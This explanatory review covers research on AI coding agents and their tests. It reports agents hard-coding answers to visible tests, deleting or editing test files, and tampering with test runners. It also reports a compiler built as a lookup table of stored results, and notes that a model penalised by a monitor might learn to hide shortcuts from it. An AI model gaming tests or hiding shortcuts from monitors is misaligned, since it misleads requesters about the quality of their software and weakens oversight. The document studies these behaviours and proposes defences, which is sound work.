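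The tests were fair on 145 of the problems. The table gives the percentage of these on which each agent took a shortcut or interfered with the tests.

| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote in answers to particular tests | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Changed the test files | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Deleted a test file | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Used a partial method that suits many tests | 0.7 | 20.7 | 0 |

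Outright cheating was rare. The one solution in the "changed" row was correct even under the original tests, and Gemini deleted test files only after its correct programs had passed, apparently to tidy up. These cases would be a nuisance in a real project, but they aren't false passes.

Claude's partial methods are harder to classify. Some solve small inputs properly but return a fixed answer for large ones, because that answer is usually right. This could be an attempt to satisfy the tests or the best the agent could manage. On three problems, such a solution passed the held-out tests as well as the visible ones.

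The other nine problems had unfair tests. Some accepted only one of several valid answers, and others contradicted the problem description. Codex hard-coded specific answers on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the contrast with the fair problems is large. Gabor and colleagues suggest that agents are more willing to hard-code a valid but arbitrary answer than a wrong one, since GPT-5 almost never passed the altered LiveCodeBench tests in ImpossibleBench.

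The researchers later tested newer models with a common scaffold and found no clear overall trend, but Anthropic's reasoning models took fewer shortcuts with each release. However, newer models also solve more of these problems without shortcuts, so they might take shortcuts again on harder ones.

Held-out tests were an imperfect way to identify shortcuts. Across the three agents and 154 problems, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Seven of these involved outright cheating, three used partial methods, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Some solutions that involved cheating failed the visible tests, so examining only passing solutions would have missed them.

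### Larger programs and the gap between visible and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures cheating on much larger programs by comparing results on visible and held-out tests. Its 30 tasks range from a program that reads JSON data, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a specification and visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining, grouping and filtering separately, while a held-out test uses all three in one query.

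The measure is simple:

Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed)

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap", where reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. They tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. Nearly all combinations came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. Claude Code's gap averaged 43 to 48 points, depending on the method used to search for better versions of the program.

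The gap tended to be larger for larger programs. At the 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeded, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. However, size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The tasks also differ in other ways, such as language. Most of the small ones are in Python, and all of the largest are in C or Go.

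In one clear case of reward hacking, Codex was asked to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a computer. It instead produced a table of about 2,900 lines that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored results. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. But Zhao and colleagues found such deliberate exploits to be rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together, or missed unusual cases.

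This kind of gap can arise even when an agent doesn't try to game the tests. Suppose an agent builds four features that each work alone, and any two of them have a 95% chance of working together. A test that uses all four involves six pairs, so it passes about 74% of the time (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). The visible tests all pass, and Δ is 26 points only because combining features is harder than building them. Larger programs have more features to combine, which would also help explain why the gap grows with size.

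Zhao and colleagues' other experiments support this reading for some tasks. They added tests of combined features to the visible set, which should close the gap if the agent had neglected combinations only because nothing tested them. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but it rose by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. They conclude that some combinations are difficult for these agents. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as we would expect if lack of ability were a major cause.

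SpecBench also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in a separate project, under human supervision, using a large collection of tests from the established compiler GCC. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of this 14.5-point gap came from invalid C programs that the compiler accepted but should have rejected. The GCC tests contained only valid programs, so nothing had prompted the agent to handle invalid ones. The gap can't come from tailoring the compiler to the visible tests, because it wasn't built for SpecBench.

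The gap is therefore a good measure of how much visible tests overstate a program's quality, but not of cheating. Whether the agent cheated may not matter much to the person who requested the work, because the database fails either way. The remedy does depend on the cause, since hiding some tests or forbidding special cases might stop an agent from storing answers but would not help it make four features work together.

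### Weakened tests in real projects

Experiments in which agents can edit the tests and fail repeatedly may make shortcuts unusually attractive. *Testing with Coding Agents*, the study of merged changes to 391 Java projects, shows what reaches real software. It looked for an obvious form of test weakening, in which a change removes every check from an existing test.

Changes made with agent support removed the checks from 458 of the 57,858 tests they modified (0.79%), and changes made by people alone did so in 1,658 of 336,752 (0.49%). The rate was about 60% higher with agents but very low in both groups. Most changes removed the checks from no tests, while a few removed them from many. In an estimated 22% of the projects, agent-supported changes removed checks more often than human ones. The researchers conclude that their data don't show whether agents weaken tests more than developers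 do.

These rates are per modified test. The gap is narrower per change, because agent-supported changes modify existing tests less often. About 2.5 such losses occurred per 100 merged changes with agent support (458 out of 18,375), compared with 1.7 per 100 without (1,658 out of 95,759). Neither figure includes deleted tests. Some of the losses may be harmless, because the study counts a test as having no check if a developer has moved the check into a shared function.

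More importantly, the measure misses most forms of weakening. If an agent changed the expected price of a $120 order from $108 to $120, the test would still contain a check, and the study would record one assertion removed and one added. In a typical project, about 14% of modified tests lost or changed an assertion in this way, with no detectable difference between the groups. The study can't distinguish legitimate updates from any edits that lowered the standard.

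The study includes only merged changes, so human review may have stopped other cases before they reached the data, though it is hard to say how many. The median time to merge was about 36 minutes for agent-supported changes and 9.7 hours for changes by people alone, and the typical project had only three contributors. Such quick merges don't suggest that reviewers carefully examined every test, although a developer working with an agent may have checked its work before submitting it.

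### Tests that were weak from the start

The same study offers some evidence on the third route. In agent-supported changes, 6.4% of new tests had no check of their own, compared with 10.6% in changes made by people alone. A test without a check can still fail if the program crashes, but it would pass with any price for the $120 order. Part of the difference may be because people more often put their checks in shared functions. Still, these data don't suggest that agents write tests without checks more often than people do.

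A test can also contain a proper check but never run the code it is meant to check. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) examined pull requests (proposed sets of changes) from five coding agents in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*. For merged requests that changed both code and tests, they ran each project's tests with and without the agent's contribution. The agent's tests increased coverage, the share of changed lines that ran during testing, in only 23 of 64 Java requests (35.9%) and 136 of 605 Python requests (22.5%).

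Some of the other requests couldn't gain coverage because existing tests already ran every changed line. This was true of 42.2% of the Java requests without a gain, but only 8% of the Python ones. In about three-quarters of the Python requests without a gain, the agent had added new tests that didn't run any more of its own changes. A test that never runs the new discount function will pass no matter what that function returns.

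These tests may have other uses, such as checking older parts of the project. People don't necessarily do better. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, tests ran about 51% of the new lines in a typical project when an agent had contributed and 48% when people worked alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

Neither study identifies why the tests were weak. An agent could write `<= 120_00` to get an easy pass or because it didn't think carefully about the discount, and the line would be the same. For this route, researchers can measure the quality of the tests, but they can seldom tell how much of the weakness comes from seeking an easy pass.

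### Why training rewards passing by any means

Many coding models learn partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program runs tests on each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that pass more likely. If the only test is that a $120 order costs $108, the correct discount function and the one with a special case for $120 get the same reward.

The problem is worse on hard tasks. Suppose five of 100 attempts pass by tampering with the tests. On an easy task where another 80 succeed honestly, tampering accounts for about 6% of the rewarded attempts (5 out of 85). On a hard task where only ten succeed honestly, it accounts for a third (5 out of 15). The model therefore learns much more from tampering on the hard task, although it tampered equally often on both.

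This kind of selection can happen without a language model or any intention to cheat. Gabor and colleagues recount the case of GenProg, an early system that evolved programs by keeping variants that passed its tests. For a sorting task, the test checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list. Similarly, an earlier version in the SpecBench compiler run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search program chose the table of stored answers because it scored higher on the visible tests.

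*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports results from training a coding model, Qwen-Turbo. The team used an automated reviewer to label suspicious behaviour in the model's attempts. About 60% of all attempts passed the tests.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts (%) | Passed the tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the program to visible tests | 30.0 | 51.6 |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3 | 41.5 |
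| Tampering with the tests or expected answers | 3.7 | 47.3 |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3 | 72.3 |

Attempts that interfered with the tests passed less often than average, which the Qwen team credits to its earlier work to secure the training environment. The averages don't show whether training discouraged tampering, because they combine easy and hard tasks, and a model may tamper mainly when it is stuck. If honest attempts at the tasks where it tampered would have passed only 20% of the time, a 47% pass rate would still reward tampering.

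The team then penalised attempts that a monitor flagged as suspicious, and updated the monitor as the model found new shortcuts. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that the model solved through flagged behaviour fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved without being flagged rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The monitor mainly looked for attempts to find the original fix online or in the project's records, so these results aren't evidence about weakened tests. The team also used the same kind of monitor for training and scoring, so the scores would miss any shortcut that the model had learned to hide from it.

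### How often agents do this with their own tests

Nearly all of these rates were measured on tests that someone else supplied. ImpossibleBench, EvilGenie and SpecBench all give the agent its visible tests, as did the TDFlow experiments, where programmers found seven cases of test hacking in 800 runs. The rates can't simply be applied to self-written tests. An agent given a demanding test has to satisfy it, alter it or admit failure, whereas an agent that writes its own can make the test easy from the start.

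An agent that writes its own tests also has more legitimate reasons to edit them, since they may be wrong. Counting these edits would greatly overstate cheating and would miss every test that was weak from the start.

The closest available figures come from Yu and colleagues, whose agents visibly made the wrong choice between changing the code and changing the test in 3.0–8.1% of failed tasks. These figures count both weakening a test and changing good code to suit a bad test, and they leave out weak tests that the agent never revised.

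Researchers could measure the three routes more directly by saving every version of an agent's tests and running each one on a correct program and a set of mutants. If the tests caught fewer mutants after the agent edited a failing test, and the old test had accepted the correct program, the agent weakened it. If the first version already missed most mutants, the tests were weak from the start. Researchers could check for building to the test by running the finished program on new inputs similar to those in the agent's tests. A program that gave the right discount on a $120 order but none on a $121 order would be hard to explain as an honest mistake.

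## Who should own the checks?

An agent that writes, approves and edits its own tests can hide any failure. Giving one or more of those powers to someone else prevents some errors but usually takes more time or money.

| Arrangement | Who writes the check | Who approves it | Who may change it | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | The agent | The agent | The agent | The same misreading in code and test; weak or weakened tests |
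| Separate agents | A testing agent | The testing agent or nobody | The testing agent or nobody | A misreading common to both agents; weak tests |
| The agent proposes, a person approves | The agent | The requester | The agent, with fresh approval | Wrong answers from the requester; cases nobody raised |
| A person or outside party writes them | That person or party | That person or party | That person or party | Tests that contradict the request or cover only part of it |

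### One agent or two

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined what goes wrong when one agent does everything. They gave agents 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures deform. The agents tested and revised their own code before submitting it, but 249 of the submitted programs were wrong. Language models then classified the weaknesses in each agent's testing, and a run could have several:

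- In 73.1% of the runs, the tests covered too few of the situations in the task.
- In 70.3%, the agent relied on general consistency checks, which a wrong program can also pass.
- In 28.5%, the tests contained the same error as the program.

A second agent that never sees the program can't copy an error from it, though it may still test too little.

*AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that divides the work this way. A programmer agent writes the code. A test designer, which sees only the task description, writes tests for ordinary cases, edge cases and large inputs. A script runs the tests and sends any error messages to the programmer, which revises the code. The researchers compared this system with a single agent that wrote the code and then the tests in one conversation. Both versions used GPT-3.5.

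| | One agent | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval: tests that were right (%) | 61.0 | 87.8 |
| HumanEval: problems solved (%) | 71.3 | 79.9 |
| MBPP: tests that were right (%) | 51.8 | 89.9 |
| MBPP: problems solved (%) | 79.4 | 89.9 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that writing both code and tests distracts an agent, and that flaws in its code influence its tests. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. About 12% of the test designer's HumanEval tests were still wrong, and no agent in the system could correct them, so they could mislead the programmer.

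Hamdi and colleagues tried a newer version in which the tester controls both the tests and the decision to submit. The tester can run the coder's program but can't read its source code. It keeps its tests from one version of the program to the next, and may add, rewrite or remove them. The coder receives written feedback and the names of the failing tests, but not the tests themselves.

The best result, with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in the two roles, was an estimated 97.6% chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed and an 88.8% chance that all three would. Claude Opus 5 working alone reached 96.5% and 77.1%, and no agent that tested its own work had more than a 78.8% chance of succeeding all three times. The pair's main advantage was therefore consistency. However, the researchers did not test Fable or Astra alone with these tools. Both are among the best models at writing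 this kind of code in one attempt, so some of the gain may come from the models rather than the division of roles.

The model that writes the best programs may not write the best tests. In a separate trial in which the models could not run code, Fable wrote correct programs 87.1% of the time, but 49.9% of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected all the faulty ones. For Astra, the figures were 82.4% and 82.6%. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs 54.1% of the time, but 74.3% of its tests were good. A system that uses one model for both jobs may therefore be using a model that is poor at one of them.

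### When two agents share a misreading

Separate agents built on one model may still misunderstand a task in the same way. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with formal specifications, which state in logic what a program must do. They had each model write many specifications of the same task, then compared pairs of wrong specifications. Both had exactly the same meaning in about 25% of pairs on HumanEval+ and 10% on LiveCodeBench.

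Using different models can help if the misreading is specific to one model. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes a benchmark whose tests and reference solutions come from separate agents, which by default use different model families. Neither side can see the other's code or results. But both start from the same approved description of the task, so a mistake in that description would affect both.

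If a shop owner writes "over $100" but means to include orders of exactly $100, a coder and a tester from different companies will probably both leave those orders out.

Trial attempts can expose gaps in an instruction if someone already has the right answer. While preparing TestSuiteBench, Egashira and colleagues had agents write a program and a test suite from each draft specification, then compared them with the real application and its tests. When a missing or contradictory passage caused a failure, an agent corrected the draft. The researchers repeated this until fewer than 5% of the test failures were due to the specification. An agent building something new has no finished application to consult, so it may have to ask the requester.

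### TiCoder: asking about disagreements

TiCoder tries to ask only questions whose answers will rule out some programs. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, set out the procedure:

1. The user describes a function and gives its name and inputs.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests.
3. TiCoder runs the tests on the programs and picks a test on which the programs disagree.
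4. It asks the user whether the test matches what they want. The user answers yes, no or undefined.
5. After a yes, TiCoder discards the programs that fail the test. After a no, it discards those that pass. After "undefined", it keeps them all.
6. It repeats the last three steps until it reaches a limit or runs out of tests, then returns the approved tests and a ranked list of the remaining programs.

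Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, illustrates this with the request "Find the shared elements from two lists." TiCoder asks about two tests:

```python
common([1, 2, 3], [2, 3, 4]) == [2, 3]    # the user answers yes
common([1, 2, 2], [2, 2, 3]) == [2, 2]    # the user answers no
```

The second answer shows that the user doesn't want duplicates in the result, which the request left open. To see how the answers narrow the choice, suppose the model had written these ten programs:

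| What the program does | Number of programs | Result for the first test | Result for the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps duplicates | 5 | [2, 3] | [2, 2] |
| Removes duplicates | 4 | [2, 3] | [2] |
| Adds an element for every matching pair | 1 | [2, 3] | [2, 2, 2, 2] |

A later version of TiCoder scores each test by how evenly it divides the programs:

score = min(programs that pass, programs that fail) / max(programs that pass, programs that fail)

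All ten programs pass the first test, so it scores 0/10 = 0, and the user's yes eliminates nothing. The second test scores 5/5 = 1, and the user's no eliminates the five programs that keep duplicates. It doesn't eliminate the program that returns [2, 2, 2, 2], because the user said only that [2, 2] is wrong. If TiCoder had asked for the right output instead, the answer [2] would have left only the four correct programs.

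The "undefined" answer is for tests that have no correct output, such as one that runs a square root function on −4 when the function is meant only for positive numbers. Such tests can waste the user's time. In one case, TiCoder's top-ranked test used an empty list. Eight programs passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The function wasn't meant to handle empty lists, so the correct response was "undefined", which gave TiCoder no useful information.

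### The study of 15 developers

In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested whether such questions help people judge code. Fifteen programmers, nine of them from academia, each completed three short tasks. For each task, they were given five programs, one of them correct, and had to decide whether any was correct and, if so, which one.

Each participant used a different assistant for each task. One assistant showed all five programs. Another first asked whether each of two tests should pass, and removed the programs that conflicted with the answers. The third gave only the tests' inputs and asked the participant for the outputs.

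| | No questions | Should this test pass? | What should the output be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |

The pass-or-fail questions roughly doubled the share of correct judgements. Both kinds of question significantly reduced mental load, but the differences in time and the rise from 40% to 64% could be due to chance.

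Participants made more mistakes when they had to supply the output. One task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that was missing from a sorted list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to work out the answer themselves said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it. A single wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so the researchers consider it essential to let users skip a question.

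The study was small, and its design favoured TiCoder in some ways. The researchers chose tests that would eliminate at least one faulty program, and the participants judged short functions against a written description rather than what they themselves wanted.

The researchers also simulated a perfect user by using each problem's reference solution to answer the questions. With GPT-4-32k, TiCoder ranked a correct program first on 67.1% of MBPP problems before any questions, 81.6% after one pass-or-fail question, and 83.7% after five. Real users make mistakes, so these figures are an upper limit, but they suggest that one well-chosen question can provide most of the benefit.

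### Why the requester has the last word

Lahiri presents TiCoder as an example of intent formalization, which means translating an informal request into specifications that a program can check. These range from a few tests, through contracts, to a complete description from which a tool can generate correct code. He argues that formalizing intent matters more as people review less AI-written code, because checkable specifications, unlike the prose that tools such as Spec Kit produce, may become the only practical way to compare that code with what the user wanted.

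A model can write the specification as well as the code, so someone has to check the specification too. Lahiri proposes automating part of this by testing whether the specification accepts examples of correct output and rejects altered ones. He describes a specification for the shared-elements task that expert reviewers had rated as strong. It requires every element of the result to appear in both lists and allows no duplicates. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, it accepts the correct result, [2, 3], but also an empty list. An automatic check exposed this flaw, though such a check relies on someone knowing that [2, 3] is correct.

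In Dai and colleagues' formal account, a request is the set of behaviours the user has in mind, and a specification is the set of behaviours it allows. A program can prove that two specifications allow the same behaviours, but it can't prove that a specification matches the request, because only the user knows what the request means.

Agreement between specifications is a poor test of whether they are correct, since a model can repeat a mistake. The function `can_arrange` finds the last place in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, and should return −1 only if there is no such place. Of the 30 specifications Qwen3.6-Flash wrote for it, only five were correct, while eight contained the same mistake of allowing −1 for any list, so a vote would have picked the mistaken version.

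Their method makes it harder for a model to repeat its mistakes. It cuts several of the model's specifications into fragments and uses them to build two small formal languages, designed to give the same specification a different structure in each. The model then writes new specifications in both languages. The method accepts a specification only if a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

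This can detect two kinds of problem:

- **Mistakes that appear in only one language.** The accepted specifications that allowed the correct outputs rejected 98.6% of faulty programs on HumanEval+ and 96.2% on LiveCodeBench. The best alternative method reached 92.8% and 78.3%.
- **Ambiguous requests.** One HumanEval problem asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another, but doesn't explain what to do if the second word is empty. In one language, eight of ten specifications required the answer "false" in that case. In the other, all ten required "true". The disagreement reveals a question for the user, but it can't answer it.

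The method accepted a specification for only about 30% of HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of LiveCodeBench tasks, and it accepted some wrong specifications. Depending on the model, 44% to 69% of the accepted HumanEval+ specifications met the strictest standard for correctness, although some may have missed it only because the solver ran out of time. The method is therefore more useful for finding questions to ask the user than for replacing the user's answers.

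### Tests from a person or an outside party

The requester could avoid this problem by writing the tests herself. TDFlow resolved far more issues with human-written tests than with its own. However, *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which found that developers rarely write tests before prompting an AI tool. The shop's owner probably can't write tests at all.

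An outside party can write the tests instead and keep them hidden, so the agent can't edit them or easily tailor its code to them. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes a trial in which agents had to recreate an interactive data table as a reusable library for Angular, a framework for building websites. After each check, the agent saw only the names of 222 tests and whether each had passed. The agent also had a working version of the table to copy, so the required behaviour was unambiguous.

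The tests could still miss part of the request, and the paper's subtitle warns that agents "deliver what you check, not what you requested". The tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library and checked how that page behaved. If an agent built the table directly into the page, the page would behave the same way, but other developers would have no library to reuse.

Outside tests can also contradict the request, as some SWE-bench tests do. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks for contradictions before the coding agent starts. One agent reads the task description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in a formal language that a computer can run. Another agent translates the tests into that language, and a third connects the two so that the computer can compare them. If they conflict, the system proves that any program that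 follows the specification must fail a test.

Suppose an outside tester's test requires a discount on an order of exactly $100, although the request says "over $100". SpecGuard could reveal the conflict, but its proof wouldn't show which side is wrong, because a model wrote the specification. The owner would still have to decide whether the discount applies to a $100 order.

### Does reviewing tests save any work?

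Wang and colleagues object that relying on tests can leave people with just as much to read. When an AI tool writes both the code and the tests, the tests are not independent evidence, so the user has to check whether they reflect the request. The researchers call this "a lateral shift, not reduction, in cognitive load". They accept that a test is worthwhile when it records a requirement once and saves people from checking it repeatedly, but they think many requests don't justify the effort. They add that tests may not suit users without technical training.

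The volume of tests strengthens this objection. In TestSuiteBench, Claude Opus 5 typically wrote hundreds of tests for a single application. In the talk *A Harness for Behaviour*, Thoughtworks programmer Vaccari (2026) says that generated tests are even harder to read than generated code.

One reply is to ask the user only about cases where reasonable programs would behave differently, as TiCoder does. Its questions reduced mental load in the study, but the participants would otherwise have had to compare five programs. Even one question is extra work for someone who would have accepted the first program without reading it, although it may prevent a mistake. The approach also becomes computationally demanding for larger software. Lahiri notes that TiCoder has to generate many versions of a program to find where they differ, and lists choosing questions with less computation as an open problem.

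Another reply is to make the tests easier to read. Vaccari recommends having the AI build a program that runs the tests, called a test runner, and draft the test cases as a table in a text file. A person then corrects the table and adds missing cases. For the discount code, it might look like this:

| Order | Code | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | TENOFF | $50.00 |
| $100.00 | TENOFF | $100.00 |
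| $100.05 | TENOFF | $90.05 |
| $120.00 | TENOFF | $108.00 |

The shop's owner can check this without knowing how to program. She might notice that she wanted the discount to apply to a $100 order, or that she always rounds half a cent down. But she might miss that no row covers a customer with two codes, so the agent should ask about that separately.

*Approved Fixtures*, a guide to this kind of testing, recommends checking the test runner carefully once. After that, a person needs to review only the readable files of inputs and expected results. If an agent later changes the program so that a $100 order gets the discount, the owner would see a change like this:

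```diff
- | $100.00 | TENOFF | $100.00 |
+ | $100.00 | TENOFF | $90.00  |
```

In the guide's version, the runner itself writes the new total into the file. The file becomes a test only when the owner approves that total. Without a human check, the runner would just be copying output, which Beck warned against.

The software developer Ivett Ördög advocates a similar approach called Approved Scenarios. A person examines each scenario and freezes its expected result. If the program later produces a different result, the person has to approve the scenario again. Böckeler, of Thoughtworks, has tried it and considers it a promising way to gain confidence in an agent's work. However, she and Vaccari report their own experience, not a controlled trial.

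Fresh approval keeps the reading manageable because the owner sees only results that have changed. It works only if she reads them, and she might start approving them unread if every small update produced dozens of changes. The agent can fix a broken import without consulting her, but any change to an approved total should go back to her. Changes to the test runner need review too, because a faulty runner could report a pass for every row while the table stayed the same. The owner can't judge that code, so she would need a programmer to check it.
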